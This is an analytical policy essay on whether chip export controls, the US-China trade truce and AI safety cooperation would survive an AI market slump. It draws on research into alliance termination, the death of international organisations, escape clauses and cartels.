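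In 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent. The banks campaigned fiercely against them, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version that would raise requirements for the largest banks by about 9 per cent. Britain and the EU then postponed some of their own rules on trading risks so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage. No government left the Basel Committee, but each could cite another's delay as a reason for its own. AI testing standards could weaken in the same way, even if every institute kept attending the meetings.

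Whether these precedents apply to AI depends on what causes the crash. Herstatt and the banks of 2008 failed because of the risks that the new rules addressed. If AI shares collapsed because a model had caused a wave of cyberattacks that closed payment systems, voters would blame unsafe AI, and governments would have a reason to demand better tests. If shares collapsed because companies had borrowed too much to build data centres, governments would look at lending and accounting instead. After the internet boom ended in 2000 and the Enron and WorldCom accounting frauds came to light, Congress passed a law on company accounts and audits, not on internet security.

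The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is closer to the first kind of crisis. The Soviet Union admitted the accident two days later, only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and specifies what information to give. The United States and China have not yet agreed on a similar duty to report AI accidents or on what information to give.

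A disaster wouldn't necessarily bring rivals together. If investigators traced an attack to a Chinese model, Washington might respond with tighter chip controls and fewer meetings. Bessent already argues that American companies need to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But Trump announced his joint guardrails while facing criticism over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The timing is weak evidence that trouble with technology can make a sceptical president more open to cooperation, though nothing in NPR's account shows that AI caused the outages.

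### When a call for caution moves the market

Safety measures might also cause an economic shock. Technology shares reportedly fell in September 2026 after several AI executives called for slower development. Investors had reason to worry, because an AI company's share price includes expected profits from models it has not yet built. Delaying those models would delay the profits and reduce the developer's need for new chips in the meantime.

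It is hard to say how much of the fall the executives caused. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel by 14 September amid crises in the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea, according to a headline carried by Wallstreetcn, and expensive oil hurts shares of all kinds. A call for caution from an AI company may also alarm investors because it suggests that the people who know the models best think something could go wrong. A fall caused by that fear would be a reaction to the danger rather than to the proposed remedy.

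Politicians who watch share prices may decide to avoid any agreement that could slow AI companies down. The measures that Washington and Beijing are known to have discussed in September or November would leave companies free to train and sell what they like. These were a hotline, a comparison of testing methods and a promise about military decisions. An agreement to hold back a model until it passed a joint test could slow companies down. Investors could work out the cost on the day it was announced, but nobody would see an accident that it prevented.

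## What keeps such arrangements in place

Governments rarely withdraw openly from international agreements. Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often they abandon their commitments, so political scientists have counted the agreements that lasted as well as those that failed. Between 1945 and 2010, the United Nations Treaty Series recorded 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties and only 572 unilateral exits. Military alliances are a closer comparison, since most of those treaties have little in common with a ban on selling chips.

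### Broken alliances and dead organisations

Leeds and Savun's *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006) covers 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Members broke 105 of them and renegotiated 75. Another 47 ended on schedule, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and 44 were still in force in 2001 or had given way to an equivalent alliance. Leeds and Savun estimated the risks of breaking and renegotiating an alliance separately, since the causes may differ.

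Leeds and Savun found that an alliance was 88 per cent more likely to end early, in either way, if a member's share of world power had changed by more than 10 per cent since the alliance began. A change in a member's political system raised the risk by 53 per cent. A decline in outside threats raised it by 62 per cent, though this result depends on the threshold used to define a decline. They didn't test recessions or trade disputes. Their index of power includes steel output and energy use, so a slump could affect it, but only if it hit one country much harder than the rest. A fall in AI markets that hurt every chip supplier would barely change the index.

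Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, studied 561 bodies created between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent office. By 2015, 218 of them had ceased to exist. She found that closures clustered around wars and other political upheavals, and that bodies with global membership or broad mandates tended to last longer than others.

Her later article, *What kills international organisations?* (2021), compares periods of upheaval with calmer ones. Around the two world wars, organisations died at rates of 35 and 27 per cent a decade. The rate during the Great Depression was 22 per cent, not much above the 19 per cent of the relatively calm years from 1950 to 1955. Technical bodies, which usually last longest, had a death rate of 29 per cent in the Depression, against 24 per cent for others. This is a mild warning for AI testing institutes,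 but it rests on few cases, since only 15 organisations of any kind died in those ten years.

The supplier coalition has most of the features that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni associates with early death. It is small and new, deals with security, and has no central office. But it doesn't meet her definition of an organisation, so her death rates are no guide to how long it will last.

### Whether economic trouble predicts exit

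An organisation can survive when members leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914 and finds that many were temporary and meant to force changes in the organisation. An earlier study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, covering 493 organisations since 1945, examined the causes of about 200 withdrawals. The main factors were a growing gap between a state's foreign policy preferences and those of other members, and earlier departures by other members. Nationalism was not the key driver, and the study included economic growth only as a control variable.

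Financial crises seem to help some organisations survive. Among 448 bodies that existed between 1970 and 2014, those whose members had more currency, banking and debt crises were less likely to cease to exist. The estimated chance of lasting 60 years was 86 per cent if the members had no crises and 97 per cent if they had six or seven a year between them. Currency crises accounted for most of the effect, which appeared in economic organisations but not in security or technical ones. The likely reason is that governments in a currency crisis need the International Monetary Fund or a regional lender. They wouldn't need chip controls or AI tests to recover from a slump, so a crisis probably wouldn't help these arrangements survive in the same way.

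Economic conditions alone are therefore a weak predictor of exit. Changes in power, threats and domestic politics predict it better, although the researchers tested those more thoroughly. None of the studies covers informal export-control coalitions, which a government can weaken without formally withdrawing. An arrangement's design may also affect whether it survives, and six features seem particularly relevant to AI.

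### Catching cheats

In the game between suppliers, slow detection made withholding harder to sustain.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, is a good example of how violations of an agreement can be detected. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

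The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, has no inspections but is still in force. Poor detection let the Soviet Union secretly run a huge weapons programme in breach of the convention for nearly two decades, which defeated the treaty's purpose without ending it.

Estimates of how China gets around the chip controls are uncertain. The Straits Times reported an Institute for Progress forecast that, by the end of 2027, China would get a third of its compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Most of the industry thought renting was legal, so only the smuggling was clearly evasion. Singh and The Straits Times give single figures with no range or method, so the figures are hard to judge.

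Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Governments this uncertain about the scale of smuggling will find it hard to agree on whether the controls are worth their cost.

### Paying those who lose sales

Compensation reduces the temptation to sell by replacing some of the income that a company or country gives up. A treaty on North Pacific fur seals is an unusually direct example. By 1911, hunting at sea had brought the herds close to collapse. Japan and Canada agreed to stop hunting at sea, and in return the United States and Russia each gave 15 per cent of the skins they took on land to Japan and 15 per cent to Canada. The herds recovered. The treaty lasted through the Depression and ended only in 1941, after Japan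 withdrew.

Compensation probably helped sustain the 1911 fur seal treaty, since Japan and Canada received skins only while it lasted. But CoCom's core controls outlived most American economic aid by decades, so compensation isn't always necessary. It matters most when the countries giving up sales don't share the fear that motivates the restriction.

The US government gives none of its share of H200 sales to the countries whose toolmakers forgo Chinese orders. Compensating them would be expensive, since the MATCH Act alone could cost ASML roughly €6.5 billion a year in sales, and companies would have an incentive to exaggerate their losses. Guaranteed orders from American chip factories might be easier to arrange than cash, though those factories would need fewer machines in a slump.

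### Room to bend

An escape clause lets a government break a rule for a while without leaving the agreement. B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) argue in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable when governments can't predict future pressure at home. Governments have to give something up when they use the clause, or they would use it all the time.

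Suppose breaking a rule is worth 1 to a government in an ordinary year and 5 in a bad one. If the government loses 3 by using the escape clause, it will use the clause only in a bad year. If it loses 0.5, it will use the clause every year. If it loses 6, it will never use the clause, and in a bad year it might leave the agreement.

Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt (2008) found support for this in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* Countries able to impose anti-dumping tariffs were more likely to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and accepted tighter limits on their ordinary tariffs. Leeds and Savun similarly found that alliances with a fixed term were 168 per cent more likely to end in renegotiation but no more likely to end in violation.

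It is difficult to decide how much governments should have to give up to use an escape clause. The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, had one that required governments that used it to compensate their trading partners or face retaliation. In the 1970s and 1980s, many governments avoided it by pressing exporters such as Japan to limit their own sales. The national security exception has the opposite problem, because a government that invokes it owes no compensation. The United States used it to justify its 2018 steel tariffs and rejected a WTO ruling against them in 2022.

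The allies have no common rule on when a government may license extra sales of chipmaking tools to China. If the Dutch government allowed such sales during a slump, it could therefore appear to be defecting, even if it planned to end them after a year. A public limit on the quantity and duration of such sales would reduce that risk, but Chinese chipmakers would also know from it when to stockpile.

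### Law or discretion

A rule written into law is harder to trade away or relax under pressure from a company, and it survives a change of leader more easily. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* compares bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. When power passed to leaders with a different base of support, non-democracies were more likely to abandon alliances early, but democracies were not. Leeds and Savun also found that alliances involving democracies were less likely to end in violation.

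If democracies are reliable partners because courts and legislatures constrain their leaders, that reliability may not extend to American chip controls, which an executive agency can suspend by publishing a notice.

Formal ratification does not seem to be enough to keep an arrangement in place. Leeds and Savun found that members broke ratified treaties about as often as less formal alliances, but were less likely to renegotiate them. A law can therefore make an arrangement harder to change without making members more likely to comply. Congress put commercial satellites under strict export rules in 1998 and did not give the president back the power to relax them until 2013, despite years of complaints from the industry.

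Many laws also return some discretion to the president. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 wrote the American embargo on Cuba into law, but it let presidents suspend one of its harshest provisions, the right to sue over confiscated property, for six months at a time. Presidents did so continuously until 2019. How firmly a chip bill would bind a president therefore depends on its waivers as well as its bans.

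### Keeping controls out of tariff talks

If governments negotiate export controls separately from tariffs, a dispute over cars or soybeans is less likely to weaken the controls. However, data on military alliances seem to favour linking security and trade. Leeds and Savun found that alliance agreements that also covered non-military cooperation were 62 per cent less likely to end in violation, perhaps because a member that broke its military promise could lose the trade benefits too.

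Leeds and Savun acknowledge that friendlier countries may simply sign broader agreements. Adding benefits to an agreement also differs from offering to give up part of it. If Washington gave the Netherlands better trade terms for as long as it controlled chipmaking tools, the controls would become more valuable to the Dutch, but if Washington lifts a control on China in return for minerals, the deal itself removes the control.

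Linkage can also end both kinds of cooperation at once. In 1974, Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from nearly 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had begun before the law passed. Linkage seems to work better when both governments agree to it than when one imposes it.

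### A small number of sellers

Research on business cartels suggests that having few suppliers helps less than it appears to, even though each can watch the others and no outsider can easily replace the goods they withhold. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of many industries and found no simple link between concentration and successful collusion. Cartels lasted about five years on average. Cheating broke up some of them, but new competitors and the difficulty of adjusting terms to changed conditions were bigger threats.

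Competition from Chinese toolmakers and Huawei threatens the chip export controls. A slump would too, because it would change conditions for all the allies, and they have no agreed procedure for revising the controls. But governments have one advantage over illegal cartels, since they can meet openly and enforce their own rules.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals generally end organisations. That makes sense for a body with 150 members, but it offers little reassurance about lithography controls, which depend on Dutch participation.

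The table shows how far each of the three arrangements has the six features.

| Feature | Chip controls | The truce | Safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of cheating | Good for large machines, poor for smuggled chips | Good for tariffs and published rules, weaker for slow licensing | Poor: no inspections and no agreed duty to report incidents |
| Compensation | None agreed; the AI boom replaces some lost sales | Each country gets concessions, often for different industries | Little needed while companies give up few sales |
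| Escape clauses | National licences, but no common limit on exceptions | Suspensions can lapse without a set penalty | Mostly unnecessary, since commitments are voluntary |
| Rules fixed in law | Weak in the United States unless Congress passes the pending bills | Very weak: both governments rely on executive suspensions | Very weak for joint tests and the US-China dialogue |
| Separation from tariff talks | Partial: the main chip limits stayed out of the published deals | None | Good for the testing network, poor for the US-China dialogue |
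| Few suppliers | Strong, especially for lithography | Strong for some goods, such as gallium | Moderate: few companies build the leading models, but many can adapt open ones |

### Agreements that require little

Even an arrangement with none of these features may last if it requires little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom make this point in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They define an agreement's depth as how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. A government can easily comply with a promise to do what it already planned. Deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishments.

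*On Compliance* (1993), by the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, argues that governments usually mean to keep their promises, and that violations often come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill. If so, help and discussion would work better than punishment. The argument applies better to a poor country that can't inspect its ports than to a rich one that wants to export more machines.

Leeds and Savun found that alliances that required military coordination in peacetime were about twice as likely to end in violation as those that did not, which supports the objection about depth. They had predicted the opposite and offer no clear explanation, but members may have found these alliances harder to honour because they demanded more. An alliance's survival can also mean little in practice. Kenya took no active part when its ally Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977–78, yet the two countries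 reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so it counts as having continued.

The objection applies strongly to the truce, which mostly restored the position of September 2025, and to safety talks that leave companies free to release what they like. It applies less to the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines, which Chinese factories would buy. But even there, it is hard to measure how much the arrangement changes Dutch policy, because nobody knows whether the Dutch would now sell those machines if Washington stopped objecting.

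A slump can also make an agreement deeper without changing its terms, because a ban on sales to China costs Nvidia far more when it has idle capacity. The survival of the main chip controls through the boom is therefore weak evidence that governments would keep them in a long slump.

### Why lasting agreements are hard to reach

As in the game between suppliers, an agreement is easier to enforce when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time. James Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that such an agreement is also harder to reach, because each government has more reason to hold out for better terms if they will last for decades.

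Suppose two governments are choosing between two safety agreements. One is worth 3 a year to the first government and 2 to the second, and the other reverses those values. Without an agreement, both get nothing. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 that expects its rival to give in within three years would rather wait for its preferred agreement than accept the other today. With a discount factor of 0.5, it wouldn't wait even one year. Two patient governments may each wait for the other to give in and go without an agreement in the meantime.

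Fearon's argument may help explain why Washington and Beijing can renew a truce for two months but haven't settled the disputes behind it. Neither gives up much by accepting imperfect terms until January. A permanent treaty on AI testing would be worth more, but both would fight harder over who may inspect what. Distrust and disagreement could produce the same delay, so the truce isn't strong evidence for the argument.

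His argument also applies to the MATCH Act. The Dutch have more reason to resist limits that might bind ASML indefinitely than limits that expire. The House version's five-year term lowers the stakes and gives both governments a date by which to renegotiate. But if the governments expected no renewal, one that sold in the fifth year would lose almost no future cooperation.
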